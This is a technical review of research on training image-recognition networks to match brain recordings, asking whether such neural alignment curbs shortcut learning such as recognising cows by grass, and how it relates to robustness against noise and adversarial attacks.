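final prediction = *p* × (object alone) + (1 − *p*) × (object and context)

Here *p* is the network's confidence in the prediction from the object alone. Suppose a cow is standing on a beach. From the object alone, the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, but adding the sand lowers this to 0.3 and makes "camel" more likely. If *p* is 0.8, the final probability of "cow" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. If the cow is hard to make out and *p* is 0.2, the probability falls to 0.42 and the network answers "camel". The network has an advantage over ordinary classifiers because it receives a box that marks where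 the object is.

Some researchers count dependence on context as a sign that a network is brain-like. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) tests networks for the drop in accuracy that people show when the background does not fit the object, using this index:

scene incongruence = (accuracy on fitting scenes − accuracy on unfitting scenes) / (sum of the two)

A network that scores 90% on fitting scenes and 60% on unfitting ones has an index of 0.2. A network that ignores the background has an index of 0, so it lacks the effect seen in people. A network can therefore become more human-like on this measure by relying more on the background, such as using grass to recognise cows.

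### When the brain's biases help

The brain thus has biases of its own, and copying them helps only in tasks they suit. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. A learner with the human tendency to overlook small local cues might have missed the token and done better at other hospitals. But if a disease shows up only as a small patch in one part of the lung, the same learner would overlook the core feature.

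Even a perfect copy of human vision would therefore still take shortcuts. It would rely on some spurious cues less than current networks do and on others just as much. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medical and other safety-critical applications, people may want a system that makes better decisions than humans do.

### Brain similarity and resistance to attacks

The largest comparison of existing networks concerns adversarial robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the scores of 118 networks on 106 benchmarks with their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The networks came from Brain-Score, a public library that rates networks on how well they match brain recordings and human behaviour, and on "engineering" benchmarks such as accuracy on distorted images. The researchers ran the attacks at three strengths. At the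 strongest setting, an attack could change each colour value by 1/255 of its range, which is weak by the usual standards of such tests. They chose small changes so that the networks would differ in how many images they still got right.

Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack, a correlation of about 0.36. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy at the two stronger attacks, where some of the individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with it. The engineering benchmarks, which do not measure similarity to the brain, explained the most variance, up to 27%.

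Individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Hoak and colleagues report that the six with the strongest positive correlations all measured selectivity for texture. Two of the benchmarks they name use recordings of V1 and V2 responses to texture images. The others they name are cue-conflict tests, where a higher score means more shape answers. On those tests, networks that chose shape more often tended to resist attacks better, so the correlation is not evidence that a preference for texture makes networks robust.

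The cue-conflict result also does not show that the robust networks used fewer shortcuts. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise shape bias on such images without making a network more sensitive to shape. The choice of networks matters too, because Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven with a simulated V1 stage that AutoAttack could not run on.

### Recordings made with unusual images

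*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a poster presented in May 2026, is more relevant to shortcuts. It compared 70 ImageNet-trained networks with fMRI recordings from people who had viewed natural or synthetic images. The researchers measured each network's *effective robustness*, which is how much better it does on unusual images than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. If networks with 76% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically score 40% on a set of unusual ones, a network that scores 46% has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points. This adjustment matters because networks that do better on ordinary images tend to do better on unusual ones too.

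Networks that were more robust to changes in texture matched early visual areas (V1 and V2) better, whichever kind of image the people had viewed. For the later areas (V4 and IT), brain similarity correlated with robustness only when people had viewed synthetic images, not natural photographs, which counts against the idea that matching IT will help. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how useful the other correlations are. Robustness to texture changes is also only partly relevant to shortcut learning, because researchers disagree about whether texture is a spurious cue.

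*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* reports fMRI responses from eight people to 284 synthetic images. These responses revealed differences between models of the brain that the same people's responses to natural images had not. One possible reason is that synthetic images can separate cues that appear together in natural photographs, such as cows and grass.

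*Brittle Brain Encoding* (2025) found a more general problem in models that predict brain responses from the internal activity of AI systems. All the models did about equally well under the conditions used to fit them, but none generalised to new ones. The drop in performance was usually larger than the differences between the models. A small lead in brain similarity on familiar images may therefore mean little.

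### Why these correlations do not show cause

Suppose a researcher compares ten ordinary networks with ten adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks all have somewhat higher brain-similarity scores and much higher accuracy under attack, but the two measures are unrelated within each group. Across all twenty networks, the measures will be strongly correlated, even though raising a network's brain similarity by some other means might not make it more robust. Differences in training data, augmentation or size could produce the same kind of correlation.

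*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) provides direct evidence that robustness can come before similarity to the brain. It compared standard and adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. The adversarially trained versions matched people's fMRI responses better on several measures and made it easier to identify which image a person had been viewing, even though their training had included no brain data.

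*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons* also found an advantage for robust networks. Researchers altered images in ways that a network predicted would change an individual neuron's response. Images made with an adversarially trained network controlled the responses far better than images made with an ordinary ResNet. The robust network mostly strengthened contours, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary one mostly changed textures, such as fur-like patterns.

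These results make it plausible that robust networks and brains share some features, but we cannot tell from them whether adding brain-like features would make a network robust, let alone stop it from using grass to recognise cows.

### Rankings that do not separate networks

Another weakness of brain-similarity rankings is that very different networks get nearly the same score. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found this with nine architectures, once they had trained the networks and fitted them to fMRI responses to 62 images of objects.

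In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found the same result with 47 newer networks. They used fMRI recordings from ten people who had each watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. For each brain region, they estimated a 95% range for how much the top network's average score would vary with a different sample of people. They treated any other network whose average fell within that range as effectively equivalent to the top one.

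In most brain regions, several networks performed equivalently. The best overall included V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabeled video, versions of CLIP, and a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. These networks differ in training data, objectives and architecture. On linear prediction, the best networks matched a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so this test can barely distinguish them.

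The ranking did separate some networks, such as a family of 26 ResNet-50s trained on indoor scenes that consistently scored below the rest. With only ten people, the range around the top score may be wide enough to hide real differences between the best networks. The benchmark therefore seems useful for identifying poor matches to the brain, but not for ranking good ones.

Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test. They take one region of a person's brain, such as V1, and measure how closely its activity matches each visual region in another person's brain. This gives a profile that is stable across people and differs from region to region. A network layer that resembles V1 should have a similar profile, matching V1 well and later regions less well. All the networks fell short of the agreement between human brains, and some that had tied on the ordinary score had very different profiles.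 The test ruled out the V-JEPA networks for most regions despite their high rank.

They conclude that a network can be useful for predicting brain activity without working as the brain does, and note that researchers rarely use causal tests to check claims that a network is like the brain. The profile test rules out some networks, but like the ordinary scores, it cannot show which cue determines a network's answer.

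## Why brain data might steer a network away from shortcuts

Neural alignment can show whether making a network more brain-like would make it rely less on grass, because experimenters change the network's internal activity and then test its answers. Correlations among existing networks cannot show this. The argument that alignment should work rests on several assumptions, and little evidence supports some of them.

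### The alignment objective

Neural alignment minimises the task loss plus λ times the brain loss. The task loss is usually cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the right label a high probability. The two losses can be computed on different pictures. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) alternated between photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled pictures in ten classes, and greyscale pictures that mice had viewed while the researchers recorded from V1. Training on either kind of picture changed the same weights.

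The brain loss has to compare two systems with different numbers of units. One option is squared error. The experimenters add a matrix *W* of adjustable weights, which turns a layer's activity *f* into a prediction of the recorded responses *r*, and average the error over the pictures:

brain loss = mean of ‖*r* − *Wf*‖²

Lin, Lee and Kuo (2026), in *Play the (Mis)Match*, used a squared-error loss to pull a network's features towards patterns of fMRI voxels.

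Matching similarity matrices avoids the need for *W*. Li and colleagues subtracted the average response from the response to each picture, then took the cosine of the angle between the results for each pair of pictures. This gives a similarity *S* between −1 and 1. They did the same with the network's activity, and for each pair the loss was

brain loss = [arctanh(*S* in the network) − arctanh(*S* in the brain)]²

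The arctanh function stretches the ends of the similarity scale, so the same gap between brain and network produces a larger loss there. The loss is 0.14 if the brain's similarity is 0.8 and the network's is 0.9, but only 0.01 if they are 0 and 0.1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables as wholes. If *K* and *L* hold the dot products between the centred responses of the brain and of the network, then

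CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional, so the loss can be 1 − CKA. Li and colleagues note that their loss is close to CKA when similarities are not near −1 or 1. Mineault and colleagues list an experiment with 188 macaque IT neurons that used a CKA loss.

These losses treat unwanted features differently. Suppose some of the network's units respond to grass but the recorded brain area does not. Under squared error, *W* can give those units a weight of zero, so keeping them does not increase the loss. A similarity-based loss penalises them, because they make any two pictures of pasture more alike in the network than in the brain.

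*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) argues that cosine similarity cannot handle highly nonlinear relationships between brain and network responses. It proposes Deep CCA, which passes both through learned transformations and then maximises the correlation between the results. This extra flexibility may have the same drawback as *W*, because a learned transformation can also discard the grass units.

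### The argument in four premises

For alignment to reduce shortcut learning in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Brain responses follow core features more than spurious cues.
2. The recording preserves this preference.
3. Matching brain responses to ordinary photographs passes the preference on to the network.
4. The network's final layer then bases its answers on the core features.

### Which features brain responses favour

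In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, people overlooked several cues that networks used, but the participants' behaviour does not show where in the brain their preference for other cues arises. For shortcuts such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a promising place to look, because its responses to an object stay fairly stable when the background changes.

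For shape and texture, evidence from IT suggests that brain data might not steer a network away from shortcuts. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from macaques that viewed new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The researchers could decode both shape and texture from IT responses, but they decoded texture more accurately. They also tested whether the neural response to a sample image was closer to the response to an image with the same texture or to one with the same shape. The texture match was consistently closer, and this bias was about as strong as in artificial networks. The researchers suggest that people's preference for shape requires further computation, perhaps downstream of IT. If they are right, a network could match IT perfectly and still have a texture bias.

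V1 is an even weaker source of guidance against shortcuts. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaces the V1 similarity matrix with one computed from raw pixels and still finds some gain in robustness to noise. To the extent that the two matrices agree, V1 responds similarly to two pictures that share a lot of pasture, even if they show different animals.

In some tasks the scene is the core feature. Lin and colleagues, for example, wanted networks to recognise a kitchen by its spatial layout instead of the food in it, and they describe their voxel patterns as less sensitive to such shortcut cues. *Object and Scene contributions to neural representations in natural images* gives a reason to doubt this. It compares two accounts of what high-level visual areas represent, one based on a scene's objects and their relations and the other on its overall layout.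 Both accounts matched responses in scene-selective areas about equally well, so a network aligned with these areas might learn about the food as well as the layout.

### What the recording leaves out

Even if a brain area favours core features, researchers record only part of its activity. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* points out that the monkey recordings in an earlier alignment experiment came from neurons that responded to only part of the visual field. If that part usually contains pasture, the recordings will mostly reflect the pasture, even if other neurons in the area respond to the cow.

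Noise is another obstacle. Li and colleagues showed 100 pictures ten times each, which let them average out much of the noise, but they showed 5,000 others only once. Similarities computed from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with the averaged ones. To reduce the noise, they trained a three-layer CNN to predict the neural responses and computed similarities from its predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.73. They also gave less weight to unreliable neurons. In their data, similarities varied less between recording sessions than between repeats of the same picture, so the choice of neurons mattered less than noise.

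A drawback of this denoising is that the network learns to match another network's predictions, and that other network could have learned shortcuts of its own. If it predicted a neuron's response to cows partly from the grass, it would pass that error on. *Brittle Brain Encoding* found poor generalisation in models of brain responses, which makes this a realistic worry.

### What matching on ordinary photographs transfers

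Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels. The ground (grass or sand) points to the right label 95% of the time, and the animal's body does so 90% of the time, because some animals are small or partly hidden. The two cues are independent given the label, so among pictures of cows, for example, a misleading ground is no more common when the body is hard to make out.

The body and the ground then agree in 86% of pictures. If each is coded as +1 for cow and −1 for camel, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Now take an idealised brain area that represents only the body, and compare it with two networks, using linear CKA on a large set of pictures:

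| Network | CKA on ordinary pictures | CKA if body and ground are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Represents only the ground | 0.52 | 0 |
| Represents body and ground equally strongly | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The second network represents everything the brain area does, but it also still represents the grass. On ordinary pictures its brain loss (1 − CKA) is 0.13, whereas it would be 0.29 if the cues were unrelated. The correlation that makes the shortcut useful therefore also weakens the pressure to remove it. A real brain area may also respond to the ground, in which case matching it would strengthen the network's representation of grass.

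The brain loss can use a separate set of pictures, so experimenters could show an animal pictures of cows on beaches and camels on meadows while recording its brain. They would need a control with the same pictures but shuffled recordings, because training on unusual combinations might help the network even without useful recordings.

Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analyse a linear version of alignment. In their model, the right answer is a weighted sum of input features plus noise, and the measured brain activity responds to only some combinations of those features. A first stage learns from recordings which combinations these are. A second stage fits the weights β to labeled examples:

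loss = mean squared error + λ × ‖part of β outside the brain's combinations‖²

In the limit of large samples, all the benefit of brain data comes from variation in the test inputs that does not affect the measured activity. For example, recordings can train a network to recognize cows without relying on grass only if grass does not affect the recorded responses.

The benefit is also sensitive to the misalignment *m*, the size of the part of the true weights that the recordings don't capture. Lewis and colleagues measure the value of brain data in extra labeled examples, and its maximum is proportional to 1/*m*². Their fMRI-like setting has 4,096 input features, 410 brain features and a true weight vector of length 1. If the label noise has the same variance as the signal, their formula gives a maximum of about 1.3 million examples at *m* = 0.05 and about 13,000 at *m* = 0.5.

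Lewis and colleagues' model has no spurious cue in the sense used here. Its input features are uncorrelated during training, so with enough labels it would learn to ignore grass even without brain data. Alignment reduces random errors in the model's weights, whereas a shortcut is a systematic error that more data of the same kind will not correct. They also find that recordings irrelevant to the task can still help slightly, which is another reason to run a shuffled control.

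### What the final layer does with better features

Suppose that everything so far has gone well and the body is now easier to read from the network's activity. The final layer still has to use it. In the cow and camel example, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from the two cues in log-odds:

score = *b* × ln(0.90/0.10) + *g* × ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.20*b* + 2.94*g*

Here *b* is +1 if the body looks like a cow's and −1 if it looks like a camel's, and *g* is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A positive score means "cow". Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the ground determines the answer whenever the cues disagree. The classifier is therefore right on all the pictures with the usual ground and wrong on all the others, which gives it an overall accuracy of 95% and a conflict accuracy of 0%.

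If alignment makes the body 97% reliable, its weight rises to ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48. The body then determines the answer, and conflict accuracy rises to 97%. At 94% reliability, the body's weight is only 2.75, so the ground still determines the answer and the classifier gives the same wrong answers with less confidence. Adding core information improves conflict accuracy here only if it changes the order of the weights.

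The jump is so abrupt because both cues are all-or-nothing. If each cue instead varies in strength, following a bell curve around the average for its class, a faint patch of misleading grass can lose to a clearly visible body:

| Reliability of the body | Conflict accuracy, all-or-nothing cues | Conflict accuracy, graded cues |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 75% |
| 94% | 0% | 85% |
| 97% | 97% | 92% |

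Real photographs are probably closer to the graded case, in which a modest improvement in the core feature does some good.

Alignment could also work by making the type of ground harder to distinguish. If the final layer could separate grass from sand only well enough to get 85% of labels right, the weight of the ground would fall to 1.73. The body, still 90% reliable, would then outweigh the ground, and conflict accuracy would be 90%.

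Alignment could also help because real networks are not ideal classifiers. The *a* × *μ* formula in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* implies that amplifying the body's signal to more than about 1.28 times the strength of the ground's would make the network prefer the body, without changing how reliable either cue is. The paper also finds that networks are biased towards features that take fewer nonlinear steps to recover from the input, so alignment could help by making the body's shape simpler to extract.

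None of this constrains the final layer, which learns from pictures in which grass still predicts "cow". In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with frozen features, the final layer followed the more predictive cue even though the features came from training that favoured shape. Experimenters can check for this problem by fitting a classifier on biased data with the rest of the network frozen. Lewis and colleagues' linear model avoids the problem because its penalty applies directly to the weights that produce the answer. A similar penalty on the final layer of a deep network would discourage that layer from using features that do not help predict brain responses, but the penalty would not exclude grass if the brain area responds to grass.

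The layers between the matched one and the final one matter too. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data to estimate how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy on clean test pictures. It finds that shortcut learning involves the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious cue and deep layers mostly forgetting the core feature.

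Li and colleagues let training determine which of five layers in an 18-layer network to match to the mouse recordings, and it usually selected layer 5. A match there might change how the network encodes grass, but a dozen later layers could still discard information about the cow. Aligning a deep layer with IT seems more likely to preserve the core feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* recommends choosing the layers separately for each dataset and architecture.

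### Simulations with an artificial teacher

Mineault and colleagues tested whether matching internal activity can pass on a desirable property. They used a robust network in place of a brain, which let them record every unit without noise and generate as many examples as they liked.

Their main simulation used MNIST-1D, an artificial task in which each "digit" is a list of 40 numbers. They first trained a small CNN with three convolutional layers adversarially to resist attacks, then used it as the teacher for student networks with the same architecture. Some students learned only to reproduce the teacher's labels, while others also matched its similarity matrices at all three convolutional layers, always on clean examples. The number of different training examples ranged from 5,000 to 640,000, but every student trained for the same number of steps.

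The published objective is

loss = (1 − β) × label loss + β × similarity loss

with β between 0 and 300. A β above 1 would reward wrong labels, so either the formula or the range is presumably a misprint.

At the smallest data size, accuracy under attack was:

| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and similarity matching | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

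Similarity matching closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary and adversarial training, although the matching used no attacked examples. It also raised accuracy on clean examples. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most one further percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that roughly doubling the computation spent on adversarial training would also add one point.

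The researchers repeated the test with photographs from CIFAR-10 and a much larger teacher, this time matching only a middle group of layers. Matching again made the students more robust, but the benefit shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity, up to 10% of the size of that activity. Real recordings are probably much noisier. For instance, Lewis and colleagues set their fMRI model so that noise made up 60% of the variance in the response to a single presentation, which they describe as broadly consistent with recent datasets. Averaging over repeats or denoising with a predictive model would narrow the difference.

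These simulations support the premise that training a network to match a teacher's responses to clean inputs can transfer a property of the teacher, at least when the recordings are nearly perfect. The property in question was resistance to adversarial attacks, so the simulations do not test spurious cues. Such a teacher might even pass on a greater reliance on backgrounds, which Moayeri and colleagues found in many adversarially trained networks.

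A simulation of shortcut learning would need a teacher network trained on pictures in which cows and grass are unrelated, and student networks trained on pictures in which they nearly always appear together. Experimenters would train the students to match the teacher's activity on those same biased pictures, then test how accurately they recognize cows away from grass. They could also vary how often one appears without the other in the matching pictures, to measure how much the correlation weakens the transfer from teacher to student.

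## Networks trained on recordings from visual cortex and tested on perturbed images

Several groups have trained image classifiers to match recordings from visual cortex and then tested them on noisy, blurred or adversarially altered images. These networks were usually more robust than ordinary ones. The tests measure robustness to corruption and adversarial attacks, so their relevance to shortcuts such as relying on grass in the background depends on why the networks improved.

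### Mouse V1 and random noise

Li and colleagues recorded from about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time while mice viewed greyscale photographs for half a second each. They averaged the similarity matrices from eight recording sessions and used the result as the target of the brain loss while training an 18-layer ResNet on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. They then tested the network on pictures with added random noise.

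At the highest noise level, the aligned network classified about 50% of the images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the brain loss. Mineault and colleagues list the gain as 22.5 percentage points, but that figure does not appear in the original paper. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly. Putting more weight on the brain loss made the network more robust to noise, and a 34-layer ResNet trained on 100 classes also benefited.

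The researchers ran two controls. One used a shuffled version of the mouse similarity matrix. The other used similarities from the layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image network, that earlier work had found to be most like V1. Both controls improved accuracy on noisy pictures, though by less than the mouse data did. Similarities computed from the raw recordings, without the denoising model, did not give the full benefit either.

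For adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test pictures that would make the network answer wrongly. A larger median change means a more robust network:

| Target of the extra loss | Median change to any one pixel (ℓ∞) | Median overall length of the change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Random similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
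| Mouse V1 similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Random similarities produced about half of the improvement on both measures, so only the rest can be credited to the mouse brain rather than to adding a constraint of any kind.

The improvement was also small in absolute terms. The median attack on the ordinary network changed a pixel by about 0.6 of a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and the mouse data raised this to 0.9. Li and colleagues report more than seven steps for adversarial training (0.029 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). They point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against kinds of attack it did not include, whereas the brain loss does not target any particular attack.

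### Macaque V1 and fourteen corruptions

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of corruptions in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. They recorded from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed 24,075 greyscale photographs. As in the mouse experiment, they first trained a network to predict the recordings and used its predictions as training targets. They then trained a version of VGG-19 to classify small greyscale pictures from 200 ImageNet categories while a readout from one of its middle layers learned to reproduce those predictions. The loss for the V1 predictions was squared error, and the training procedure automatically adjusted the balance between this loss and the classification loss.

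The test images had 14 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each kind, the researchers divided the network's accuracy by an ordinary network's, then averaged the ratios. This score gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles badly, since a rise in accuracy from 4% to 8% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

The monkey-trained network did better than the ordinary one on 9 of the 14 corruptions. The gains were mostly on noise, blur and digital effects, with none on weather effects as a group. A shuffled control gave no benefit. When the researchers varied the mix of neural and classification data, networks that predicted V1 responses better also tended to be more robust, even after adjusting for their accuracy on clean images.

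They also compared the monkey-trained network with a stronger baseline than an undefended network. They trained this baseline copy on corrupted pictures, froze its layers up to the middle one, and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. The monkey-trained network, which had seen no corrupted pictures, often performed almost as well as this copy. A network trained on corrupted pictures throughout would probably have done better than either.

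To find out what the monkey data had changed, Safarani and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the activity of the middle layer. For a picture *x*₀ that produces activity *f*(*x*₀), they looked for the picture *x* that solves

minimise ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖² subject to ‖*x*‖ ≤ *r*

The limit *r* restricts the total contrast in the reconstruction, so the contrast has to go to the components of the picture to which the layer is most sensitive. In a simple approximation, the reconstruction keeps a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of each component, where λ is the layer's sensitivity to that component and γ is larger when the limit is tighter. A component keeps 90% of its strength if λ is nine times γ, and 10% if λ is a ninth of γ.

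The researchers applied this method to 70 uncorrupted photographs and used a separate model, DeepGaze II, to predict where people would look. When contrast was limited, the monkey-trained network's reconstructions had more of it in those regions than the other networks' reconstructions did. This matters for reliance on backgrounds because salient regions often contain the main object. If the layer is more sensitive to the cow than to the pasture, the cow might be easier for later layers to use. However, those later layers had no neural targets and could still have relied on the pasture. Safarani and colleagues describe the analysis as purely correlational.

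### Macaque IT

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used recordings from IT instead of V1. According to Mineault and colleagues, the 2022 study's network became more resistant to attacks on two image sets, HVM and COCO, after it was aligned with 188 macaque IT neurons.

HVM pictures show computer-rendered objects on unrelated natural backgrounds, while COCO pictures are ordinary photographs of everyday scenes. In ordinary photographs, objects are correlated with their backgrounds, which weakens alignment. Recordings made with HVM pictures avoid this correlation, so they could help reduce a network's reliance on backgrounds, but resistance to attacks doesn't show whether they did.

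### Human fMRI along the ventral stream

If a brain-like representation is what makes these networks robust, recordings from later visual areas should help more than recordings from V1. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, using fMRI data, mostly from one person who had viewed 9,841 different photographs.

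They compared seven regions: V1, V2, V4, the lateral occipital area (LO), the ventral occipital area (VO), the posterior parahippocampal cortex (PHC) and the temporal-occipital area (TO). For each region, they trained one ResNet-18 to predict the fMRI responses to a photograph. They then trained a second ResNet-18 to classify photographs into 50 ImageNet categories while an added output layer, the neural head, learned to reproduce the first network's predictions. The brain loss was again squared error, but applied to features from just before the final layer.

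All seven guided networks resisted attacks better than the controls. The improvements were modest and similar for V1 and V2, larger for V4, larger still for LO, VO and PHC, and largest for TO. The order was the same for several other kinds of attack, including AutoAttack. It also held on the small images of CIFAR-100, though with smaller gains, and when the researchers froze the features and used them for captioning. Data from three other people produced a similar hierarchy.

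One of the four controls had no neural head. Another learned to match the output of an untrained network with random weights. The other two had V1 or TO targets that belonged to a different, randomly chosen photograph. None of the four was much more robust than the others.

The shuffled controls are weaker evidence here than in the mouse experiment. If the target is unrelated to the current photograph, the best the neural head can do is predict the average response, which requires no change to the network's features. A similarity loss with shuffled targets still changes the features, which may be why Li and colleagues' shuffled control had some effect. The random-weights control is more informative because its targets depend on the photograph.

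A control guided by a network trained on photographs without brain data, like the VGG-19 control in the mouse experiment, would have been useful. Later visual areas carry more information about object categories, and perhaps any target with such information, from a brain or not, makes a network more robust.

Data quality may also explain the order of the regions. TO had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictions, and Shao and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this or the region's role in processing shape explains its lead. That lead is somewhat surprising because TO is a motion-sensitive area that researchers rarely study for object recognition.

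The same work includes a cue-conflict test of shape against texture. The unguided network and the other controls mostly gave texture answers, while networks guided by later regions gave a larger share of shape answers. To check whether this was just because the guided networks were smoother, meaning their outputs changed more slowly as the image changed, the researchers trained five more networks with a strong penalty on large weights. These were about as smooth as the guided networks but less inclined towards shape, especially compared with those guided by later regions. Guided networks also resisted attacks computed on the unguided network better than equally smooth networks did, so the brain data probably changed which features they used.

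As with any shape-bias score, the larger share may reflect fewer texture answers instead of more recognised shapes.

A later revision of the paper, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), proposed a geometric explanation. If each picture is a point whose coordinates are the responses it produces, the pictures of one category form a cloud. Along the ventral stream, these clouds become more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary. The guided networks inherited both properties, which predicted how much their robustness improved. Training on information about the clouds alone, without the full neural responses, qualitatively reproduced the hierarchy of gains.

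This could explain resistance to attacks, because an attack has to push a picture out of its own cloud and across the boundary. But a network with well-separated clouds may still rely on backgrounds. If nearly all the cows are on grass and nearly all the camels are on sand, a network can separate the two clouds very well by representing the ground.

### The case for coarse image structure

A more specific proposal is that training on brain data makes a network rely on the coarse structure of a picture instead of its fine detail. Researchers measure coarseness by *spatial frequency*, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern at 3.5 cycles per image repeats every 64 pixels and can represent only large areas of light and dark. A pattern at 56 cycles per image repeats every 4 pixels, which is fine enough to represent fur.

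Li, Caro and colleagues (2023) argued for a link between robustness and reliance on low frequencies in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) summarise two parts of the evidence in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*: neurally aligned networks relied more on low frequencies, and networks became more robust when the researchers deliberately biased them towards low frequencies, for instance by adding a fixed blurring layer at the front. The blurring layer complicates the result because it also changes the gradients that an attacker uses to compute a perturbation, so a network can look robust because the attack has become less effective.

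Subramanian and colleagues (2023) found that people recognise objects mainly from a narrow middle band of spatial frequencies, the "human channel", which Shao and Ren's team place at 28 to 56 cycles per image. Noise severely impaired recognition within this band but had little effect outside it. Networks that relied more on this band tended to resist adversarial attacks better.

Blurring does not distinguish between the two explanations, because it removes high frequencies only gradually. The best results in the 2023 work came from a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5. If that is in pixels and the image is 224 pixels wide, the blur leaves 50% of the contrast at 28 cycles per image width and 6% at 56. The benefit could have come from the part of the middle band that remained after blurring.

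Shao, Ren and colleagues first measured which frequencies the fMRI-guided networks relied on. They attacked each network, kept the perturbations that changed a correct answer, and calculated how much of their energy fell into each frequency band. The reasoning is that an attacker with a limited budget spends it where the network is most sensitive. They then compared the change in each band, relative to the unguided network, with the gain in robustness. The main rank correlations across the seven guided networks and three controls were:

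| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation is negative at 7 to 14 cycles and almost perfect in the middle band, so the pattern is more complicated than a shift from fine to coarse detail. Other attack methods and strengths gave similar frequency profiles. But guidance from later regions could change both frequency reliance and robustness, producing a correlation of 0.98 across ten networks without any causal link between the two.

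### What happened when researchers imposed the bias

To test for a causal link, Shao, Ren and colleagues trained new networks without brain data and biased them towards chosen frequencies by replacing 30% or 50% of the training photographs with altered versions. A photograph is a sum of wave patterns, and the alteration shifted the waves outside the chosen band by random amounts while keeping their strength. This scrambled the shapes those waves carry but left the information in the chosen band usable.

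The manipulation worked, in that the networks relied more on the intended frequencies. If that reliance were the source of robustness, they should also have become more robust:

- **Middle band only:** the networks were less robust than ordinary ones, and the stronger version of the bias made them worse.
- **Middle and lowest bands together:** the networks were again less robust than ordinary ones, although the guided networks had shown increased reliance on both bands.
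- **Low frequencies:** the networks were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so, depending on the range of frequencies.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled only one frequency band at a time. Scrambling the middle band reduced robustness, but less than scrambling the lowest frequencies did. These results make it very unlikely that the middle band explains the benefit of brain data, despite the correlation of 0.98.

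A bias towards low frequencies can match some of the robustness gained from brain data, but the guided networks seem to have got most of their gain in another way. The guided networks had started from pre-trained weights, unlike the new networks, so for a fair comparison the researchers trained some low-frequency networks in the same way as the guided ones. One of these shifted towards low frequencies about twice as much as the guided networks had, but it was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted up to four times as much and became as robust as the LO-guided network, which had barely shifted.

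The imposed biases also did little or nothing to make the networks' representations more similar to the brain's. This fits the researchers' view that reliance on certain frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They acknowledge that their method biases a whole network at once, whereas individual neurons in the brain prefer different frequencies, so a bias built into the architecture might work differently.

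The macaque V1 experiment supports the same conclusion. Safarani and colleagues matched the frequency content of noisy images exactly to that of reconstructions from the network trained on monkey recordings. The matched images still had more background noise and weaker edges than the reconstructions, so a change in frequency sensitivity could not fully account for what the network had learned.

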